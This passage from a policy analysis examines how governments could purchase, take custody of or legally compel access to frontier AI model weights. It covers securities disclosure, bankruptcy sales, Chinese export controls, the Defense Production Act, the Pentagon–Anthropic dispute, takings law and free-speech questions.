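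Those few people would be giving up far more than Kazakhstan did. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and Zvi puts third-quarter revenue alone at $16.8 billion. The company has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. Once all the capacity is ready, it will also owe SpaceXAI, which supplies it with Nvidia chips, about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. If a government bought its best model exclusively, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips, and the obvious use for them would be to train a replacement.

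The company would lose a research tool as well as a product. Zvi says the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A developer might therefore refuse to give up even a model it had never offered to customers.

A company may also care what the buyer does with the weights. Kazakhstan did not object to American plans for its uranium, but Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon in early 2026 because the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that the dispute was really over who sets the limits. Selling the weights would let the government set them unless the contract restricted their use, and the company would be unlikely to discover a breach.

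Other parties can complicate the sale even if they can't forbid it. Lenders' loan terms often limit large asset sales. Customers may have contracts for a service the company could no longer supply, and cloud hosts hold the running copies. Hosts can also influence the government directly. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards of Fable 5, an Anthropic model that the government then restricted.

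### Keeping the purchase secret

News of a purchase could attract thieves, so a government might prefer to buy quietly. That is difficult if the seller is listed on an American stock exchange, because listed companies must report a material agreement outside their ordinary business within four business days of signing it. An agreement is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

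The company must also report when it completes the sale of a significant amount of assets, which generally means that their book value or price exceeds 10 percent of its total assets. Weights may have almost no book value, because accountants usually treat research costs as an expense, so the test would depend on the price. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand by Zvi's account, which would put its threshold above $13 billion. A cheaper sale could fall below this threshold and still be material under the first rule.

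The US government could get around both rules by classifying the agreement. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars companies from putting classified information in their public filings, and defence contractors already report revenue from secret programmes without describing them. Other governments can't use this exception to buy from an American company.

If the government bought exclusive control of a popular model such as Claude and took it off the market, customers would notice within minutes, even if the deal were classified. A secret purchase is feasible only if the government buys a copy of a model that stays on sale, or buys a model the company has never announced. Buying a copy adds a holder, so only secretly buying an unannounced model would reduce proliferation. Even then, the directors, lawyers and engineers involved would have to keep quiet and avoid trading the company's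 shares.

A private company has no duty to announce the deal to the public. But its investors would probably hear about it, and a company preparing to list its shares must give buyers a prospectus without misleading omissions.

### A leading developer at home

A leading American developer that is still selling a model could accept custody in place most easily, because it would keep its customers. The board could agree without a shareholder vote, but the cloud hosts would have to let government guards and security staff into their data centres. An exclusive purchase is more realistic before release, when no customer depends on the model. The US government would be the buyer and could also forbid a sale to anyone else. What it could compel if the company refused is a separate legal question.

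Restricting sales of a model can make a company more willing to sell its weights to the government. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how the administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to its cyber models, told OpenAI to delay a release, and took Fable 5 off the market with export controls. A model that the government won't let a company sell is more like Kazakhstan's surplus uranium than a working product. The comparison is uncomfortable because the government would have created the surplus it was buying.

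Francis (2026), the head of an AI company that serves police forces, argues that the government should help pay for models whose sale it restricts, through guarantees or direct finance for training runs. The public would get weakened versions, while the government and its partners would use the full ones. Eventually, the government might become the sole funder and user of the most advanced models. His main aim is to preserve America's military lead, and he doesn't ask for title or custody. Still, a government that paid for a training run could more easily require security and exclusivity in the contract before any weights existed, so it wouldn't have to find backups and customers' copies later.

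Francis concedes that the money may be unnecessary while investors value leading developers at close to $1 trillion. Leicht thinks the government and the developers already depend on each other. The government needs the developers to keep its strategic edge and a strong stock market, and the developers will accept a good deal of control to stay in the race. If he is right, the government could get custody as part of that bargain without buying anything.

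### A developer that runs out of money

A failing developer is the closest match to Kazakhstan in 1994. It wants to sell, it may have stopped using the model, and it can't afford to train another. Its security is probably getting worse too. Ulba's workers went months without pay, and the engineers guarding a failing company's weights can quickly find other jobs. After the Canadian computer retailer NCIX went bankrupt in 2017, a security consultant found its old servers for sale on Craigslist with customers' data still on the disks. A bankrupt developer's model weights could also be left on disks that are sold.

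Some struggling developers sell before they go bankrupt. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had raised about $1.5 billion, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection kept its own copy, so the deal increased the number of companies holding the models. A government that wanted to prevent such a deal would have to learn of it early, because no court has to announce a sale made outside bankruptcy.

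Bankruptcy gives the government more warning. An American developer would probably file under Chapter 11, which usually leaves the managers in charge while stopping creditors from seizing property. The managers then look for a first bidder, whose offer sets the minimum price, and ask a judge to approve the rules for an auction. Creditors normally get at least 21 days' notice of the sale. A lender whose loan is secured by the weights can bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. The judge approves the highest or otherwise best offer, and the buyer takes the property free of most earlier claims. The court can seal trade secrets, but the sale is public.

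The government could bid in the auction. It could also lend the company money to keep operating until then, on condition that the company guards the weights properly. The US Treasury did something similar for General Motors in 2009. It lent the carmaker about $30 billion during the bankruptcy, and a new company, majority-owned by the Treasury, bought the best assets 39 days after the filing. If buying a brand-new model took as long, it would use up about a third of the four-month lag before an equivalent open-weight model appeared.

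A bankrupt company's best model probably won't be new. Developers often run out of money because their rivals have better models, and by the time a developer goes bankrupt, anyone may be able to download a model as good as its own. The government would have more reason to bid for a model with no public equivalent, such as one specialised in biology or a hacking model that the company never released.

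An auction can also spread the weights. Bidders want to examine what they are buying, so the court should let them test the model on the developer's servers and give the weights only to the winner. Customers with their own copies are harder to deal with, because American bankruptcy law generally lets a customer keep using technology it has licensed even if the bankrupt company cancels the contract. The government might have to pay each one to give up its copy.

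Foreign bidders face another obstacle, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). This Treasury-led group of agencies reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, including bankrupt ones. It has 45 days for a first review and normally up to 45 more for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. In December 2012, for example, the Chinese company Wanxiang won an auction for most of the assets of A123 Systems, a battery maker that had received a large federal grant. Wanxiang bid $256.6 million, and CFIUS approved the purchase the next month. A123's military business went separately to an American company for $2.25 million. A court could likewise separate a developer's most dangerous weights from its offices, customers and ordinary products.

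CFIUS can't block an American bidder that has poor security or plans to publish the weights. It may also lack authority over a foreign bidder that wants only a copy of the file, because its rules cover purchases of a business, and a file alone may not count as one. Export controls could stop the foreign sale but not the domestic one, so a government purchase in a bankruptcy would probably be most useful for outbidding a careless American company.

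### A company in an allied country

If the US government wanted the weights of a French developer such as Mistral, the company could probably license a copy to it much as it would to any large customer. The US government would need the French government's permission to buy the company, and might also need it for an exclusive purchase of the company's main model. France screens purchases by non-European investors in sensitive fields, including AI. In 2020 it stopped the American firm Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes components for night-vision equipment. The French investment group HLD later bought Photonis.

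Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 lets ministers block the sale or licensing of software, source code and algorithms, as well as the sale of companies. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Ministers would be more receptive to an American buyer, but the power applies to buyers of any nationality.

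An ally that objected to an American purchase could guard or buy the weights itself. This would serve Washington's nonproliferation aim as long as the ally's security was good enough, and the ally wouldn't have to give a foreign government the best work of one of its few frontier companies. For a developer like Mistral, which publishes many of its weights, custody is a less pressing issue than whether its government would ask it to stop publishing. France may not want to do that if open publication is how its companies compete with larger American ones.

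Third countries can also interfere, particularly when the purchase covers a whole company. In 2001 the European Commission blocked the merger of General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies, after US officials had required only limited changes. Chambers' legal analysis *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* uses the case to show that one objecting jurisdiction can be enough to stop a global deal.

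### What happened when Meta bought Manus

The Chinese government's treatment of Manus is the best available evidence of how it would react to a foreign purchase of a Chinese developer's weights. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding and market research with little supervision. Its founders began developing it in China and moved the headquarters and most of the staff to Singapore in mid-2025. On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the undisclosed price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

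Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January. In March they restricted two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal had described this as guidance, not a formal ban, and that China's commerce ministry said it was unaware of it.

On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, announced an order prohibiting Meta's purchase of Manus and requiring the parties to undo it. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). The order included no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. The order was the first prohibition that China's investment-screening body had made public, according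 to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

It isn't obvious why China had any authority over an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. Chambers points out that Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly", and that the order referred to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in a particular company. The regulators didn't explain their legal reasoning in the order, but they may have treated the early work in China, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous transfer. The United States used similar logic in 2020 when it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business.

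Meta unwound the deal, although the order had at first looked as if it might be mostly a warning. A person familiar with the NDRC's thinking had told the Financial Times that a finished deal was hard to unwind, and Meta had already built the technology into some of its products. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (Business Times, 2026) reported that early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, planned to pay $2 billion for Manus. In August, the Chinese business magazine Caixin reported the buyback in *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026).

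Manus later announced that it had resumed independent operations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*). Its parent company then raised more than $500 million (The Standard, *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit*), so the order hadn't ruined the business. Outsiders can't tell what Meta still knows or has kept. Chambers doubts that anyone can completely delete shared data or reverse the merging of teams, and an exclusive purchase of weights has the same problem.

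Crellin notes that Manus has no model of its own and runs on Western ones. This means China blocked the sale of only an application and a team, both already outside the country, to a private company. It would be surprising if China let a foreign government buy a frontier model's weights from a developer still in the country. Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says door open* that the NDRC's spokesman said the agency had never required technology firms to refuse foreign investment. However, a foreign government's purchase of weights would look very different from an ordinary investment.

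### China's draft rules on exporting weights

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed rules that would cover such a purchase directly. The draft requires an export licence for the weights, source code and architecture of any model that was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no released Chinese model that met the training threshold and four that met the size threshold, including Kimi K3. The ranking test is much vaguer, because the draft names no ranking body and counts measures as different as safety and worldwide usage.

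The licence requirement was still a proposal in early December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it. A duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately, on 16 October. It applies when a Chinese company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes into foreign control. ChinaTalk says that the last of these "effectively codifies the Manus case" and that moving a company's legal home would no longer help. The law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) lists licensing model weights among the transactions that companies must register. The government would therefore learn of either an exclusive purchase or the purchase of a copy before the weights left China.

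China's draft export controls exempt customers' use of a model through a website, an app or a developer's servers, but treat installing a covered model on infrastructure abroad as an export, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). State media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad, according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). A foreign government could test a Chinese model as a customer, but it couldn't secure the weights that way.

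Published weights are exempt, and a government has no reason to buy them anyway. But it might want to pay a Chinese developer to keep its next model private. That payment transfers no technology, so the registration duty may not apply, but a company that took a rival government's money to withhold a product would take a large political risk at home.

China's own policy may produce some of the same restraint without payment. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the draft was partly meant to prevent misuse, including by AI systems that write and modify malicious software. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. They link this to the government's signals but don't show that the draft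 caused it, and Alibaba may simply have wanted more revenue from customers who use its servers. The draft also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, so the government hasn't turned against publication altogether.

China is very unlikely to allow American guards in its data centres, so custody in place would have to be Chinese. The Cairo Review argues that China can already steer its developers through procurement, model registration and control over computing power, and that taking them over could drive away the engineers it needs. The United States could ask China to use that influence to improve the developers' security. This might keep weights from criminals and third countries, but it wouldn't help if the American government's main fear were the Chinese state.

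### When the holder is a state or a thief

A government may itself hold weights, either because it trained the model or because it stole or bought them. The buyer then deals with a single seller that has clear authority to sell, as in Kazakhstan. However, the government may see the model as a weapon. The US National Security Agency has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review. No state would willingly give up a model useful for such work. It might sell a copy, but it would keep its own capability, whereas Russia had less weapons-grade uranium after each delivery.

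Paying a thief is more like paying a ransom than buying the model. The developer still has the model, so the payment buys only the thief's promise to delete the stolen copy and not pass it on. Monthly payments for as long as the weights stayed unpublished would give the thief a reason not to publish them. But the thief could still sell them privately to a foreign intelligence service, which would also want to keep the theft quiet.

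Past data thefts suggest that promises to delete stolen data are unreliable. When British police and their partners broke into the LockBit ransomware gang's systems in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid. In December 2024, hackers stole pupils' and teachers' records from PowerSchool, an American school software company. PowerSchool paid them and received a video that supposedly showed them deleting the files. By May 2025, extortionists were threatening individual school districts with the same data.

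## What can a government compel a company to hand over?

If a developer refuses to sell, the government needs a law that lets it take the weights or force the sale. Congress made the US government the owner of all fissile material in 1946, but it has passed nothing comparable for AI. Officials would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for factories, sanctions and patents, and most of these would not give the government the weights themselves.

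### What an agency receives when it buys AI

Federal agencies that buy AI usually get access to a model but not its weights. Procurement rules require agencies to buy commercial software under the licence the supplier normally offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet the agency's needs. Frontier developers' usual terms let customers send questions and receive answers, but don't include the weights.

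The Pentagon can get broader rights in software that it helped to pay for. If it funded all the development, it can use, change and share the software without restriction. If it split the cost with the contractor, it can normally use the software for government purposes for five years and for any purpose after that. If the contractor paid for everything, the Pentagon gets narrow rights that it can widen only by negotiation. Developers trained today's frontier models with private money, so the Pentagon's default claim to the weights is weak. The claim would be stronger if the government paid for a training run, as Francis proposes. An agency that paid only for fine-tuning might have rights in the changes but not in the underlying model.

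Even with unlimited rights, the government receives the file only if the contract lists it for delivery. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts GAO's 2006 finding that the Army and Air Force had trouble planning the upkeep of some weapons, including the F-22 fighter, because they had never secured rights to the technical data. The Pentagon usually seeks rights to operate, maintain and install a system and to train its users, but not to upgrade it. In August 2025 it published guidance on getting the rights it needs to modify AI systems, with or without the original developer. An agency following this guidance might well ask for weights, since nobody can retrain a model without them.

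Some weights are already inside government networks. Anthropic was the first frontier company to deploy models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). These networks aren't connected to the public internet, so running Claude on them requires a copy of the weights inside. The contract still determines what the agency may do with that copy, and the right to query the model doesn't include the right to take the file elsewhere.

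### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct private industry towards military needs. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the powers that Title I of the Act gives the president. He can put government orders at the front of a company's queue, which agencies do regularly. He can also require a company to accept and perform a contract, and he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but they have barely used it since.

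Priority over other customers would only get the government faster service. To get the weights, it would have to order the developer to accept a contract to deliver the file. The Act defines "materials" broadly enough to include products and the technical information that goes with them, so a weights file could plausibly qualify. But a closed developer doesn't sell its weights, and Commerce Department regulations normally let a company refuse an order for an item that it doesn't supply, or for one that it makes only for its own use and has never sold. The weights of a closed model fit the second exception almost exactly. A developer that had already licensed copies to cloud hosts or large customers would have weaker grounds for refusing.

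The Commerce Department can override these grounds for refusal, and a court would then have to decide what the Act authorizes. Some agencies have claimed that they can make a company accept contracts for things it doesn't ordinarily produce. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. Rozenshtein adds that courts distrust claims of vast authority based on ambiguous statutes, and that the Supreme Court recently struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. The government's best answer is that the developer would only have to copy a file that already exists. That makes a demand for weights easier to defend than an order to build a new model, but harder to defend than an order for ordinary service.

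The Act also has a scarcity test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The test applies to controls on a material's general distribution in that market, so it might not cover an order to one developer for one copy, though it probably would cover an order that took a popular model away from its customers. Model weights can be copied, so they aren't scarce in the way copper was in 1951, although the chips that run them may be.

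To acquire the weights exclusively, the government would also have to make the developer delete its own copies, which is hard to describe as allocation. Title II of the original Act would have suited this better, because it let the president requisition property that was urgently needed for defence and that the government couldn't get on fair terms. Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to a history of the law by Taxpayers for Common Sense.

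Other parts of the Act would help a government prepare. In 2023 President Biden used the information-gathering powers in Title VII to make developers report who possessed the weights of their most capable models and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a government could use a similar order to find out how many copies of the weights exist. Title III allows voluntary purchases. According to the Congressional Research Service, purchases and similar support that total more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall currently require an act of Congress, which would slow any sale of a frontier model.

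The Act is temporary. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025 and were next due to end on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved that date to 11 December, and President Trump signed the stopgap spending law in early September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president worried about stolen weights would then have to declare an emergency before using Title I.

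### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a later court petition in which Anthropic says the Pentagon began using the model in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September, officials insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

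Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reports that officials gave the company until that Friday to accept their terms and said they might otherwise declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to get the software anyway. An expert on the Act told Air Force Times (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*) that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe.

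Anthropic continued to refuse. That Friday the administration apparently dropped the threat, as Lawfare reported, and announced that it would remove the company from the federal supply chain. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company under two statutes. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in work for the department.

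Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws have different routes of appeal, and it got opposite results. The law at issue in California covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. In August a federal judge there set aside the designation under that law, ruling that enforcing a contract in good faith was not sabotage or subversion. The judge also found that the department had violated the company's free-speech rights, according to press reports. The law at issue in Washington covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training restrictions into it, and that the company's motives don't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon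 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked. According to the National Law Review's analysis, a supplier that can push software updates, or cut off a customer for not paying, might also qualify as a risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court still hadn't decided whether to do so. Morse (2026) thought it probably would, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s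 Case Next?*).

The reported demands concerned what the military could do with Claude. Rozenshtein considers two versions. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without Anthropic's contractual limits, it could argue that this was an order for an existing product on different terms, while Anthropic could answer that it offers Claude to nobody without those limits. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions, that would look much more like an order for a new product. In either case, Anthropic would keep the weights and could go on running the model itself.

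But if the Pentagon had held its own copy of the weights, with the right to modify them, it could have trained the restrictions out without asking Anthropic. The appeals court accepted that officials could reasonably fear a supplier changing a model they depended on, and a copy the supplier can't reach removes that fear. The dispute therefore gives the military a reason to seek weights other than preventing theft.

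It also shows how much a government can do without clear legal power. Baker observed that potential authority alone can give officials enough leverage to get what they want through consultation, and other leading developers reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. A company that sold its weights under similar pressure would, on paper, have sold them voluntarily. Pressure didn't work on Anthropic, though, and the appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

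### Can the president simply seize the weights?

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States, an arrangement close to custody in place. The companies sued, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

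Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. A president has most power when Congress has authorised the action, least when he acts against its will, and an uncertain amount when Congress has been silent. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes, so Jackson put Truman in the weakest position.

A president who seized model weights today might do a little better than Truman on that count, since Congress has never refused a power to take them. His opponents would point out that Congress once granted a general requisition power and let it lapse. Truman had more statutes to choose from. Title II was still in force in 1952, but his lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". A law on military conscription still allows the president to seize a plant that refuses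 certain defence orders, but it applies only to articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, and a commercial chatbot does not fit that description well.

Winning in court might not undo the damage for a developer. When the steel companies got their mills back, the government no longer had them. If officials copied a developer's weights during eight weeks of litigation, a judge could order them to delete the copies, but the developer would find this as hard to verify as a government buying weights would find it to verify that the seller had deleted its own copies. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing an order under the Defense Production Act would comply under protest, because defiance is a crime, while asking for an emergency injunction. That is sensible when the order is for a service, but a company ordered to hand over its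 weights has much more reason to get the injunction first.

### The Fifth Amendment and trade secrets

If Congress authorised a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. Eminent domain, the power to take property in this way, covers almost any kind of property. Courts interpret "public use" broadly, so keeping a dangerous model from thieves would almost certainly qualify. The owner usually can't stop the taking and must sue for compensation afterwards in the Court of Federal Claims.

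Model weights are intangible, as were the trade secrets at issue in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety research that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling its pesticides. The agency then proposed to use the data to evaluate other companies' products and to disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that whether the EPA had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

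From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so the EPA's use or disclosure of data submitted in those years could be a taking. Data submitted before 1972 had no such guarantee. After 1978 companies knew from the law how the EPA would use their data, so Monsanto could not claim a taking if it chose to apply anyway.

Closed weights, unlike published ones, fit the usual definition of a trade secret well. They are valuable because competitors don't have them, and developers work to keep them secret. Forcing a developer to hand them over would therefore probably require compensation, even if the developer kept its own copy. The size of its loss is less clear. The Court's concern in *Monsanto* was that rivals would benefit from the data. A government that showed its copy to nobody would do the developer much less commercial harm than one that shared it with another contractor.

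Congress might be able to get weights more cheaply by requiring every developer of a sufficiently powerful model to deposit a copy with the government as a condition of a licence to sell the model. A company that applied for the licence would know the terms in advance, as Monsanto did when it submitted data after 1978. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), however, the Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation when it made them hand over part of their crop to support prices. The government had relied on *Monsanto*, but the Court answered that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide was a valuable benefit, whereas selling raisins was an ordinary activity that the government couldn't make conditional on giving up property. Lawyers would argue over which of these selling a frontier model more closely resembles, and the government would have a better case for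 taking copies without compensation if it had strong evidence that the model was dangerous.

A narrow precedent also allows the government to pay nothing. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil depots there to keep the enemy from using them. The owners sought compensation, but in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court refused it, treating the destruction as one of the losses of war. A government that wiped a developer's servers during an attack by a foreign state could cite that case, but the case would help little with a planned peacetime acquisition.

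### Sanctions law and secrecy orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions, gives the president wide authority over transactions after he declares an emergency about a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it to stop a developer from selling its weights to a foreign buyer, or to freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. Freezing property doesn't transfer ownership to the government. The president can confiscate property under the Act only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreign parties involved. This power might cover a stolen copy that a hostile state had stored on a server in Virginia, but not the developer's original.

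The Act also exempts "informational materials", an exemption Congress added in 1988 to protect trade in works such as books and films. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are informational too, because a computer can use them to produce text. The exemption doesn't cover some export-controlled items, so it probably matters less for the models that worry governments most.

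Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies examine patent applications that might affect national security. If an agency finds that disclosure would be harmful, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. This secrecy order lasts for a year and is renewable. Someone who breaks it can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years. The inventor can claim compensation for the harm the order causes and for any government use of the invention. Several thousand orders are in force.

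These orders restrict what inventors disclose but don't take their inventions, and they apply only to people who seek patents. Developers don't put weights in patent applications, and a company could avoid the system by keeping its methods as trade secrets. An order might cover a new training technique, which would slow the spread of knowledge that the government can't contain by buying weights. The government has sometimes issued orders mistakenly. In 1978 it imposed one on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months after his university protested.

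### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment stops the US government from restricting most speech, and courts are especially hostile to orders that forbid publication in advance. Courts have extended some of this protection to computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export controls. A federal appeals court held that source code was protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another court agreed that code was speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

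Weights are a harder case than source code. People who think weights are protected speech can point to developers' choices about a model's values and how it answers. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), although several justices doubted how far that went. But nobody writes the individual numbers or can learn an idea by reading them, so a weights file is much closer to the working DVD program than to the professor's code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is open and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

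Whether model weights count as speech would matter a great deal for a ban on publishing them, but much less for a government acquiring a copy. A developer that has given the government a copy can still publish, sell or change its own, so its speech hasn't been restricted. It might object that it was forced to speak, but companies routinely hand over documents to regulators and courts without anyone treating this as a public statement.

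A forced exclusive acquisition is closer to a ban, because the developer must delete the model and can no longer publish it. If weights are speech, paying for them wouldn't necessarily resolve the First Amendment problem. The government couldn't suppress a newspaper by taking its print run through eminent domain and paying the cover price. A voluntary sale, in which the developer agreed not to publish the weights, would be legally safer. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review before publication, and let the government take the profits from a book he hadn't submitted.

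Forced retraining raises the strongest objection, since the government would be making a company change what its model says. If officials seized a model to punish its developer for criticising them, the developer could bring a separate First Amendment claim for retaliation, even if the weights weren't speech. The California judge's ruling for Anthropic rested partly on this kind of claim, but the Washington court found that the contract dispute, rather than the company's public statements, had caused its exclusion.

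A court order against publishing one company's weights would also become pointless once another company had released equivalent ones. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it abandoned the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

### Powers in Britain, Europe and China

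Other governments have laws that go further than the American ones on paper, at least in an emergency.

| Law | What officials can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Make emergency regulations to requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation | An emergency must threaten serious damage; Parliament must approve within seven days; the regulations lapse after 30 days |
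| EU AI Act 2024 | Demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation; restrict its sale or withdraw it from the market | Gives no power to take ownership |
| China's Data Security Law 2021 | Obtain data that the police or state security need for national security or criminal investigations | Officials must follow "strict" approval procedures |
| China's National Defence Mobilisation Law 2010 | Requisition civilian resources | Applies after the state orders mobilisation; the state must return the property or compensate the owner |

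Britain's emergency power is the most explicit of these, because the Act mentions confiscation without compensation. Ministers would still have to respect the Human Rights Act, under which courts normally expect the government to pay for property it takes. Parliament would probably also want a permanent law if the government intended to keep the weights for more than a month. A British order couldn't reach copies in American data centres, where an American developer would probably keep most of them.

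The European Commission can ask for the source code and for access to a model through the developer's ordinary interface or other technical means. An evaluator might sometimes need to inspect the weights, but only to check the model rather than keep it. Expropriation remains a matter for each member country, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation paid in good time.

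Member countries also have their own emergency laws. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to issue an order covering Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. The order let the government block or reverse important company decisions without owning any of the company. China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's chips, which disrupted European carmakers, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. A government that took similar control of a foreign-owned AI developer should expect the owner's home country to retaliate.

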